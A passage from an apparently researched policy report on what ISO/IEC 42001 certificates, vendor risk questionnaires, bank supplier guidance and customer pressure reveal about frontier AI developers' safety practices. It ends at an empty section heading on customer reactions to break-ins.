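Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to make audits more consistent and credible. The full text, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), requires each auditor to have worked full-time for at least four years in information technology or data protection, and at least one year in a role related to AI. Auditors also need experience of earlier audits and 24 hours of training. Someone could meet these requirements without having tested a language model for dangerous capabilities, although the audit team as a whole must understand the technology it examines.

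A certification body may not advise a client on managing AI, security, data protection or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits. These rules prevent it from assessing its own work, but it still has an interest in keeping the client, which pays for the audit and can switch to another certifier.

Before the audit, the developer tells the certification body what relevant information it cannot show the auditors because it is confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the auditors read the developer's most sensitive test results.

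Under the general rules for management system certificates, a certificate lasts three years, and the certification body carries out a smaller surveillance audit at least once each calendar year. A developer that releases a model every two months could release six between audits.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified model" therefore claims more than the auditors confirmed.

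### A developer that certifies one product line

Suppose a developer sells an office assistant to businesses, offers a free app to the public, and has a more powerful model that only its own researchers use. It seeks a certificate for the office assistant alone, and a bank that wants to buy the assistant asks to see the certificate.

The bank learns from the certificate that the developer has assessed the assistant's risks, made particular people responsible for them, and set up a way to correct failures. If the bank also obtains the statement of applicability, it can see which controls the developer left out and why. Neither document shows how often the assistant gives wrong answers or whether a rival's product is safer.

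The scope's wording determines whether the auditors looked at tests for dangerous capabilities. The assistant runs on a general model that another team trains. If the scope includes training that model, the auditors can examine how the team chooses its tests and what it does when a model fails one. If the scope covers only the operation of the assistant, the training team is outside the certified organisation, and the auditors may check little more than how the assistant's managers deal with that team, much as if it were an outside supplier.

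Under either wording, the bank learns nothing about the researchers' model, which is probably the developer's most dangerous one. The developer could store that model's weights carelessly or let it run with little supervision and still keep the certificate for the office assistant. The certificate also doesn't cover the public app, even if the app uses the same general model with weaker filters.

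Suppose the developer moves the assistant to a new model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The certificate remains valid and does not require the developer to warn the bank, whereas the GSA clause would require a contractor to warn the agency. The developer's own procedures should lead it to reassess the risks. If it fails to, the auditors might not find out until their next visit, perhaps a year later.

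The bank can learn more by asking for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and the audit report, and checking whether the scope includes training the underlying model. Some vendors make these documents fairly easy to get. Microsoft, for example, offers the certificate and audit report for its Copilot assistant on a customer portal.

### Which companies hold a certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to obtain one. Microsoft, Salesforce and Red Hat have also announced certificates, each for named products.

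| Company | Products the company links to its certificate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API through which other firms use Claude |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot |
| Salesforce | Agentforce, Einstein, Slack AI |
| Red Hat | OpenShift AI |
| OpenAI | None listed |

Anthropic's announcement of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification refers to "our AI management system" without naming products. Its support page lists the certificate for commercial products, and a separate page deals with consumer products, such as the free version of Claude. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry, doesn't state the certificate's scope either. Buyers can check whether the certificate covers training new models by reading it, since Anthropic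 publishes it.

In the announcement, Anthropic also presents the certificate as an addition to its existing safety work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The auditors may have prompted improvements, but Anthropic does not describe any practice it adopted to get certified.

OpenAI has certificates for information security and privacy, but neither its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table it updated in July, nor its *Trust Portal* lists ISO/IEC 42001 for any product. Customers can still get OpenAI's models through a certified service, because Microsoft has a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models, which includes them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. That certificate covers how Microsoft manages the service and is not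 evidence of how OpenAI trained or tested the models.

Among the other cloud companies, Google Cloud has announced a certificate, and Anaplan, a business software company, lists Amazon's cloud division as a holder. Anaplan says few vendors have one compared with the number now selling AI features.

A developer without the certificate may let outsiders examine its models more closely than one that has it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A buyer who rejected OpenAI for lacking a certificate would be giving more weight to an audit of procedures than to tests of how the models behave and whether the precautions work.

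### Who demands it

Microsoft's supplier programme is the clearest example of a large buyer writing the certificate into its purchasing rules. It covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. A new supplier cannot start work until it has met the requirements, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

Microsoft added AI to these rules in a draft it circulated in 2024, according to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024). Schellman, which certified Anthropic, was already discussing ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible way to comply. It sells audits against that standard, so it had a commercial interest in whether Microsoft would accept it.

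Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) made the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate compulsory for "Sensitive Use" systems. These included systems for credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, as well as tools that could generate disinformation to influence elections. Other AI suppliers could either hold the certificate along with security and privacy certificates, or undergo an independent assessment against Microsoft's own requirements.

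Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), published eleven months later, no longer makes the certificate compulsory. Every AI supplier must still provide independent evidence, but it can choose either an assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's requirements or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The guide does not explain the change. Too few suppliers may have had certificates, or Microsoft may have decided that its own assessment was just as good. Individual Microsoft departments can set further requirements, so some suppliers may still need a certificate.

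Microsoft requires an outside check, but not an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its purchasing software enforces the requirement by blocking new orders from any supplier whose status is red. A supplier generally has 90 days to complete its tasks and must pay for the assessment. Microsoft accepts some delay, because its staff cannot use a new supplier until the checks are finished. It does not publish how many suppliers it has turned away.

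The AI section contains 13 requirements. Their headings in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) include prohibited practices, incident notification, risk assessment, monitoring and "Failure of Intended Use". The incident notification requirement could benefit people outside Microsoft if it led a supplier to fix a fault for everyone. But no heading mentions dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights, and a supplier's risk assessment has to cover these only if the supplier or Microsoft considers them relevant to the service.

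The guide treats companies that develop large language models as AI suppliers, so the programme as written could apply to a frontier developer selling to Microsoft. Such a developer could choose the independent assessment instead of the certificate. It might also have negotiated separate terms, since Microsoft is unlikely to let its purchasing software block purchases from a developer whose models it depends on.

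Public buyers show a weaker preference for certification. American local agencies may count an ISO certificate in a vendor's favour, but that does not make it a condition of sale. The OMB memos and California's contract terms rely on documents, tests and audit rights instead. No prominent public tender, and apparently no sector regulator, requires AI vendors to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Smaller tenders may require one without attracting attention, and some companies ask about it in their risk questionnaires.

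### What older certificates changed

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence on whether certified companies behave differently. Researchers have had much longer to study ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. In all three, a company sets its own objectives and an auditor checks the system for pursuing them.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel used a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Comparing similar firms reduces the risk that other differences explain these results, but better-run companies may still have been more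 likely to seek a certificate. The results suggest that the benefits went mainly to the business and its staff, with little sign of an improvement in safety, which was not the purpose of the standard.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American industrial facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with air pollution law. They attributed the improvement to reputation, since a certificate that outsiders respect gives a company a reason to take costly steps it would otherwise avoid.

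Olivier Boiral reached a less favourable conclusion in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), based on case studies of nine certified organisations in Canada. He found that many documents and procedures were ceremonial, satisfying the auditors but only loosely connected to daily work. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how a company can pass an audit without changing much, which is hard to see in a large set of official records.

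The pollution study is the most encouraging for AI, but the facilities in it already faced legal limits and government inspectors. Inspectors could catch a manager who improved the paperwork but kept breaking the law. An AI developer that writes its own risk criteria often faces no such outside limit, so its auditors have less to compare its conduct with. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably constrain developers more where a law or contract also specified what a model must not do.

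### The value of one audit for many buyers

A certificate that many customers accept saves work for both developers and buyers. If 200 customers each sent auditors, and each visit cost the developer $10,000 in staff time, the developer would spend $2 million. A $300,000 certificate that satisfied all of them would save it $1.7 million, so it has a reason to get one even if no single customer would leave over the lack of it. Small buyers also benefit, because a city with no technical staff can at least check that a certificate is genuine and current.

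A developer has an incentive to choose the narrowest certification scope that its customers will accept. If customers ask only whether it has a certificate, the developer has no commercial reason to include its research models or the security of their weights. Certification can also make buyers less curious, since a purchasing officer who has ticked the box for AI risk may never ask for the model's test results.

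Buyers could prevent some of this by agreeing on a minimum scope. Microsoft already tells suppliers of online software that their security certificate must cover the service it is buying, not only a data centre. Its guide has no similar instruction for ISO/IEC 42001. A group of large customers could insist that a developer's certificate cover the training and internal use of its most capable models as well as the finished product.

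Even the widest scope would let the developer decide how much danger is acceptable. Buyers who wanted a limit would have to add one, for instance by requiring an outside laboratory to test each model against an agreed threshold. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for this kind of combination, since a product certification scheme can use a company's management certificate as part of its evidence. The outside auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could also examine more than a certificate covers, because their task is to assess the safeguards themselves.

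### Whether the certificate proves compliance with the AI Act

European regulators do not appear to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO's text in March 2026, and their members had until September to make it a national standard. Under the Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. But a European standard has this status only if the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and there is no sign that the Commission has done so for ISO/IEC 42001.

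ISO/IEC 42001 would also be a poor fit for the EU AI Act. ISO finished the standard before the EU adopted the Act, and European standards bodies adopted it unchanged. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while the ISO standard lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European bodies have been drafting a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system the Act requires those suppliers to have.

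A certified supplier may still find compliance easier, because it already has records of its risk assessments and of who is responsible for them.

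## Risk questionnaires that companies send to AI vendors

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate addresses only a few of a large company's concerns before it buys AI. The company usually covers the rest with a vendor questionnaire, a standard list of questions it also sends to payroll firms, cloud hosts and other suppliers. Publishers of these questionnaires have been adding AI questions since about 2024. Banks have the strongest reason to insist on answers, because regulators hold them responsible for what their suppliers do, but even banks say they often cannot get test results from the largest technology companies.

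### From intake to renewal

FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), written for financial firms, comes with a workbook that has more questions, in more detail, for riskier purchases. For example, if an insurer's claims department wants an assistant that summarises medical reports, the department first fills in an intake form that describes the product, the data it will handle and the staff who will rely on it. A risk team then rates the purchase to determine which questions follow. The workbook has one questionnaire for the buyer's own staff and another for the vendor, and it carries details from the intake form into a final report.

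The insurer would probably rate the assistant high-risk because it handles medical records. The vendor would then complete the long questionnaire and attach evidence, such as a SOC 2 report or a summary of a recent security test. The insurer's security staff would review the technical answers, its privacy lawyers would review the answers about patient data, and its purchasing department would negotiate the price. Lawyers would put the most important promises into the contract, since an answer on a form may not bind the vendor. A contributor to *HECVAT* (2021), a thread on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, wrote that her university generally asks for data protection terms even when a vendor has completed the form.

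Any of these reviewers may be able to hold up the purchase, for example if the vendor won't sign the data terms, but a senior manager can often accept the risk and let it go ahead. The vendor then typically updates its answers once a year.

### The standard questionnaires

The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes security standards for cloud services, has written the most extensive of the AI questionnaires. It released the current version, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, in June 2026. Vendors can use it to assess themselves, and customers can use it to assess vendors. The questions follow the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 security domains.

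This questionnaire is better suited than most to getting answers from the developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give the company that trains the underlying model a separate role and explain how it should apply each control. A customer could therefore ask the seller of a finished product for both the seller's answers and the developer's.

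Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. Thousands of organisations use it, according to Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates*. The 2026 edition added material on AI governance and references to ISO/IEC 42001. It added questions but no new risk domains, according to *SIG 2026* by Mitratech, which licenses the questionnaire for its own software.

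American universities use a vendor questionnaire called HECVAT, which higher education staff developed with EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology. It mainly covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and legal compliance (EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*). Version 4, released in February 2025, merged three forms into one and added AI questions that vendors answer only if their product uses AI. The current form has 321 questions (SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*). The University of Massachusetts encourages AI suppliers to keep a completed copy ready because it speeds up contracting.

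Some buyers write their own questions. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) includes a question about who developed the system and its components. A vendor that answers it fully has to name the company behind the underlying model.

### What the questions leave out

Most of the AI questions in these forms seem to be about the product the customer is buying. The examples below come from the ACLU and ProcessUnity, a vendor-risk platform that added eight AI controls to its standard assessment in March 2026.

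| What the question protects | What the vendor must say |
|---|---|
| Data protection | Whether its AI systems enforce retention and security policies in line with data privacy (ProcessUnity) |
| Reliability | How accurate the system is, how the vendor measured this, and what documents support the answer (ACLU) |
| Reliability | Whether it logs every version of the model and can show an auditor what changed (ProcessUnity) |
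| Several groups | Who developed the system, and how customers should and should not use it (ACLU) |

A vendor can answer all four without saying whether anyone tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, whether the developer has published a safety framework, or whether outsiders evaluated the model before release. The ACLU also requests documents on "other aspects of model performance". A vendor might respond with a system card that describes such tests, but it could also send just a page of accuracy scores.

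The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is mapped to NIST AI 600-1, the US standards agency's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, which include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A buyer could also use this mapping to find the controls related to this risk and ask how the developer applies them, but the developer could truthfully reply that it has a testing procedure without revealing what the tests found.

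A buyer who wanted to know about dangerous capabilities would do better to ask directly, for example, which tests the developer ran on this version of the model, what result would have delayed its release, and which outside organisation saw the results. A small vendor would have to pass these questions to the developer.

Customers may also not know that there is an AI developer to ask. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Revamping Third-Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* points out that customers often struggle to tell whether a vendor's product contains a language model. Traditional reviews can miss the model because they concentrate on infrastructure and software flaws.

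### Why banks ask more

American bank regulators have traditionally made banks responsible for overseeing their vendors, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). A bank that skips a question about a supplier therefore has to expect questions from government examiners, whereas if an insurer skips one, only its own managers may notice.

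The main text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023), issued by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It covers everything from checking a supplier before signing to ending the contract. The guidance is not binding, but banks say some examiners treat it as a list of requirements.

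Banks also use this guidance to press their suppliers for information. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other industry groups, draws on a roundtable of banks, regulators and technology companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic. Banks said they point to the guidance when a supplier resists questions about its finances, legal compliance, security or incident reporting. A bank's request is more persuasive when the supplier knows every other bank has the same reason to make it.

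Separate guidance covers the models that banks use to produce numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version in April. It advises a bank that buys such a model to understand its design, development data and performance, validate it (normally before first use), and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The same principles apply even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

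This guidance does not cover language models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under this guidance, a bank that buys a conventional statistical model to score loan applications should examine how the supplier built it. The guidance does not apply if the bank instead buys a language model to read the same applications and flag the risky ones, even though the language model is much harder to understand.

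The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks' governance, so a bank still has to manage their risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also promises a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. But a bank cannot cite the detailed section on suppliers' models when it asks OpenAI or Anthropic how they developed their models. One roundtable participant gave the exclusion as an example of a change that could damage banks' oversight of suppliers.

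### The guidance is becoming less detailed

In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association asked regulators to keep the detail in the third-party guidance, warning that banks would otherwise lose leverage. On September 11 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a shorter replacement. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

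| | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Lists what to consider in contracts and monitoring | Four general components, without those lists |
| Relationships needing most care | "Critical activities", including those with a significant effect on customers | Those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm to the bank |
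| Record of suppliers | All of them | Banks may leave out many low-risk ones |
| Bank's own assessment of risk | No special deference | Examiners consider its "reasonable judgment" |

The agencies describe the current text as overly detailed and want examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and breaches of law. That would spare banks much paperwork on minor suppliers, but it would also remove the lists that banks show to reluctant vendors. The proposal makes allowance for young financial technology companies that may be unable to share some of the information a bank requests, if other strengths make up for the gap, and an AI developer could argue for the same treatment.

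Banks want guidance specific enough to use against suppliers, but they complain when examiners apply it rigidly to the banks themselves. The OCC and FDIC have already addressed part of that complaint. On August 27 they finalised a rule that sets a higher bar for criticising a bank's practices, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Banks that worry less about criticism from examiners have less reason to delay a purchase because a vendor's document is missing.

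The 2023 guidance remains in force until the agencies adopt new guidance. They extended the comment deadline to December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Neither version gives a bank much reason to ask about dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, a supplier is higher-risk if its failure could put the bank in breach of the law or damage its finances. A model could help a stranger make a poison without causing either. Security is a partial exception. If thieves used stolen model weights to attack banks, the theft would matter to every bank, including those that had never bought the model.

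### Standard answers from large suppliers

Large suppliers prefer to complete a questionnaire once and share the answers with all their customers. If a supplier spent five minutes on each of HECVAT's 321 questions, completing the form separately for 100 universities would take about 2,700 hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers download its completed HECVAT from its self-service portal, AWS Artifact. AI developers have similar arrangements, such as OpenAI's trust portal.

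Posting documents on a portal is a reasonable way for a supplier to handle thousands of similar requests, and a small customer gets the same documents as a large one. But the supplier decides what to post. The Consumer Bankers Association complains that banks struggle to get more monitoring data than a large supplier considers sufficient. Banks may also be unable to get test results or information about how a product was developed.

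Suppose a regional bank asks a developer for the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and the developer sends only its security report and published system card. Under the 2023 guidance, the bank should record what it could not find out, consider the risk this creates and look for ways to reduce it. It might rely on an outside evaluator's report, keep the model away from customers, or have a senior manager accept the remaining risk. In each case the bank can still buy the model, and the developer's refusal is recorded only in the bank's files, which other customers don't see.

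The bank could instead refuse to buy, but the Consumer Bankers Association says banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" because so few companies supply cloud computing and advanced AI. The association wants examiners to stop criticising banks for failing to get information, so it has an interest in making banks sound powerless. A bank can choose between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete closely, but this doesn't help if all three decline to answer the same question.

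Smaller vendors can refuse too, but with less success. The university employee on the Educause mailing list called a refusal to complete HECVAT "a red flag". In her experience, the vendors that refused were usually new to the market or to higher education, and had immature security programmes. A refusal from a large developer is more likely to reflect its bargaining position, so a buyer can infer less about the quality of its work.

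The Consumer Bankers Association proposes that banks report uncooperative suppliers to bank regulators. If many banks reported the same company, regulators could consider examining it directly under the Bank Service Company Act, which covers companies that provide services to banks. The association admits that regulators have few examiners to spare and that it is not always clear which technology companies the Act covers. But it thinks the mere possibility of an examination might make suppliers more cooperative.

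It also wants a "common app", a basic set of questions that all banks and regulators would accept. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) reports that the FDIC is working with trade associations on a related plan for a voluntary standards body and a certification programme. Shared questions would concentrate the banks' demands. If the common list included a question about dangerous-capability tests, a developer could no longer treat it as one customer's odd request. But a bank that asked the question separately would look even more unusual if the list left it out.

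### Whether the answers predict incidents

Questionnaires are useful only if suppliers with good answers cause fewer problems than suppliers with bad ones. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to cybersecurity questionnaires with their later insurance claims and found that some answers predicted incidents. Companies that reported hardening their systems, such as by switching off features that attackers could exploit, were several times less likely to suffer an incident. Requiring more than a password to log in made a smaller difference, and mainly helped companies that required it everywhere.

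The companies in the study were describing their own defences for insurance purposes, and they can lose their cover if they answer falsely. A vendor trying to win a sale has more reason to exaggerate. The study also shows a correlation, which may arise because careful companies do many things well, including some that no one asked about.

Buyers can also predict incidents without asking the supplier anything. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used only signs visible from outside an organisation's network, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from its addresses. Their model flagged about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and about 10% of those that did not. Because most organisations have no incident in a given period, that 10% amounts to many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 suppliers would have a breach, the model would flag 18 of them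 along with 98 others.

A company buying AI can test a product for wrong answers and try to get past its filters, but it cannot see from outside how the developer stores its weights or what its unreleased models can do. Insurance claims won't reveal much about catastrophic misuse either, because such events are rare and most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Cybersecurity researchers could check thousands of questionnaire answers against thousands of ordinary breaches, but a question about biological weapons tests would have to be judged on other grounds, such as whether the test was hard to game and whether an outsider had repeated it.

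## Whether corporate customers pay for safety or change supplier over it

A company can still buy a model after getting poor answers to its questionnaire, so its spending is better evidence of what it values than its questions are. In 2026 large companies got Anthropic to change one of its safety practices, storing customers' prompts to detect misuse, but their aim was to control their own data. There seems to be no public case of a corporate customer paying more for a model, or leaving a supplier, because of how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities or secures its weights.

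### How much Anthropic depends on its largest customers

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. About 80% of it came from usage-based charges, most of which businesses pay. The rest came from subscriptions, which businesses also buy, so a split by pricing only roughly matches a split by type of customer. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, contrasts Anthropic's focus on businesses with OpenAI's lead in reaching consumers directly through ChatGPT. Pressure from corporate customers should therefore matter more to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

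Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that relays a Reuters report. The prospectus did not name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that also offer rival models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, though the five largest together supplied about 25%, according to Sacra, which draws on the amended filing.

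Customers therefore have very unequal leverage. Five of them provided a quarter of the nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, or an average of about $2.2 billion each at an annual rate. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and their average was $2.2 million, though the largest accounts pull that figure up. Suppose Anthropic keeps half of each payment as profit and sees a 10% chance that a customer will leave if it refuses a demand. Under the p × m × R test, refusing one of the top five has an expected cost of $110 million, which could pay for a great deal of safety testing. For the average large customer, the expected cost is $110,000, less than one engineer's salary.

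Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Customers give up the threat to leave if they sign non-cancellable contracts for several years with a minimum spend, and Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers discounts to companies that do.

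Anthropic's spending commitments can make losing a customer more damaging. It owes $69.8 billion for computing capacity and other commitments in the year from September 30, just over four times its third-quarter revenue, and it must pay much of that whether or not customers use the capacity. When capacity is scarce, however, the company can give a departing customer's share to another. It seems to have been short of capacity in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing. That spending turned the previous quarter's $974 million profit into a $567 million operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A customer's threat to leave would have more influence if Anthropic had unused capacity.

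### What buyers say they would pay for

No published choice experiment appears to have tested how corporate buyers trade price against a developer's safety practices. The nearest one is a consumer study, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), in which Zou, who works at the software company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each person made six choices, each between two imaginary plans that differed in price and in whether people read the conversations, whether the developer trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

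Zou estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal, then divided that by the effect of a one-dollar price increase to find the monthly price change that would offset the feature. On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their text out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

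Participants made these choices without spending real money, and Zou's other results suggest that people are less willing to pay than they say. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. All three features protect the user. None of the hypothetical plans included an outside test for dangerous capabilities, for example, so the experiment does not measure how much people would pay to protect others.

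Experiments give sellers little reason to rely on safety labels. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made no significant difference to whether people felt positive about it or believed it would serve their interests. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier studies of labels and certificates, which had mixed results. One explanation is that a label can raise people's trust in a system they doubt but adds nothing if they already trust it. But these results concern users' trust, and a purchasing department might treat a certificate differently.

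Surveys of companies often come from firms with a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 495 American business decision-makers, is an investor in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out. Around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, VentureBeat cited a report that companies consistently put performance ahead of price and moved to the newest models within weeks, but that finding doesn't show how safety would rank against either. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), surveys by Bain and IBM found that companies that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. However, both firms sell advice on adopting AI, and companies that invest in responsible AI may simply be better run.

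Corporate buyers surveyed about "safety" may take the word to mean data security or accurate answers. A useful questionnaire would therefore list tests for dangerous capabilities as a separate item, alongside price, performance, privacy and reliability. No public survey of corporate buyers seems to have done this.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* also explains how safety could earn a developer nothing even if buyers valued it. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, which showed that buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") won't pay the full price for a good one. Suppose a company would pay $10 more per user each month for a model it knew had been thoroughly tested, and the testing costs the developer $6 per user. If every developer claims to test thoroughly and the buyer thinks only one in five is telling the truth, it will offer only $2 more.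 A developer that does the testing then loses $4 per user, while one that makes the same claim without testing gains $2.

The paper proposes independent certification as the remedy. Certification could work for qualities the buyer already wants, such as accuracy, but it would do less to encourage tests that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

### The dispute over stored prompts

The best evidence of what companies do comes from a disagreement about data retention. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The first widely sold model under the rule was Claude Fable 5. The rule changed little for consumers, whose text Anthropic already kept for safety purposes, but it mattered to organisations with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic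 analysed their text and then discarded it.

Anthropic wanted the records to catch misuse. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many small tasks across several sessions and accounts so that each one looks harmless. A thief using a stolen company login can send requests that look ordinary individually. Anthropic can recognise these patterns only by comparing activity over a longer period. The rule was mainly a developer safety practice because it protected potential victims of attacks, but customers also benefited when it exposed stolen logins.

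Many regulated companies accepted this reasoning but said they could not use the models on those terms. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. So the companies held off on using the model, even though it was among the most capable on sale.

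Anthropic offered a compromise on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers can keep the records in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan recent activity for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen logins, but the alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text. More than 100 customers contributed to the design, including eight members of an association that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's head of Americas said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

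*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep the records themselves. They had waited five and a half months since the rule took effect. Customers pay very little for the new system because Anthropic does not charge for it. Their only direct cost is what a cloud provider bills them for storage and data transfer.

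Anthropic made a larger concession until the new system was ready. From September 1, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no stored records. In the same announcement, it wrote that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so for these customers it temporarily gave up storage it considered necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse.

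The permanent system keeps the monitoring but leaves the customer to act on alerts. If a bank employee uses Claude to prepare a cyberattack, the bank's security team receives the alert and decides what to do. A large bank will probably investigate. A company with an overworked security team may leave the alert unread, and a company whose managers are behind the misuse will not want to stop it. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether the automated systems can connect suspicious activity across customers. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic has not disclosed how much past activity the systems can compare, which matters if an attacker spreads requests over a long time.

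These buyers had leverage partly because many large companies had the same objection. Anthropic's discussions covered a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The buyers also had alternatives. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement a month earlier, according to The Stack, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer zero data retention on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

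Banks say they often cannot get test results from their largest technology suppliers. In this case they secured a redesign in less than three months, though the redesigned product took longer to arrive. The outcomes differed because banks could not use the model without the change, but they can use a model without seeing its test results. Help Net Security cautions that the customers who took part were large, self-selected buyers, so smaller companies may have minded the original rule less.

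### How customers reacted to break-ins and wrong answers

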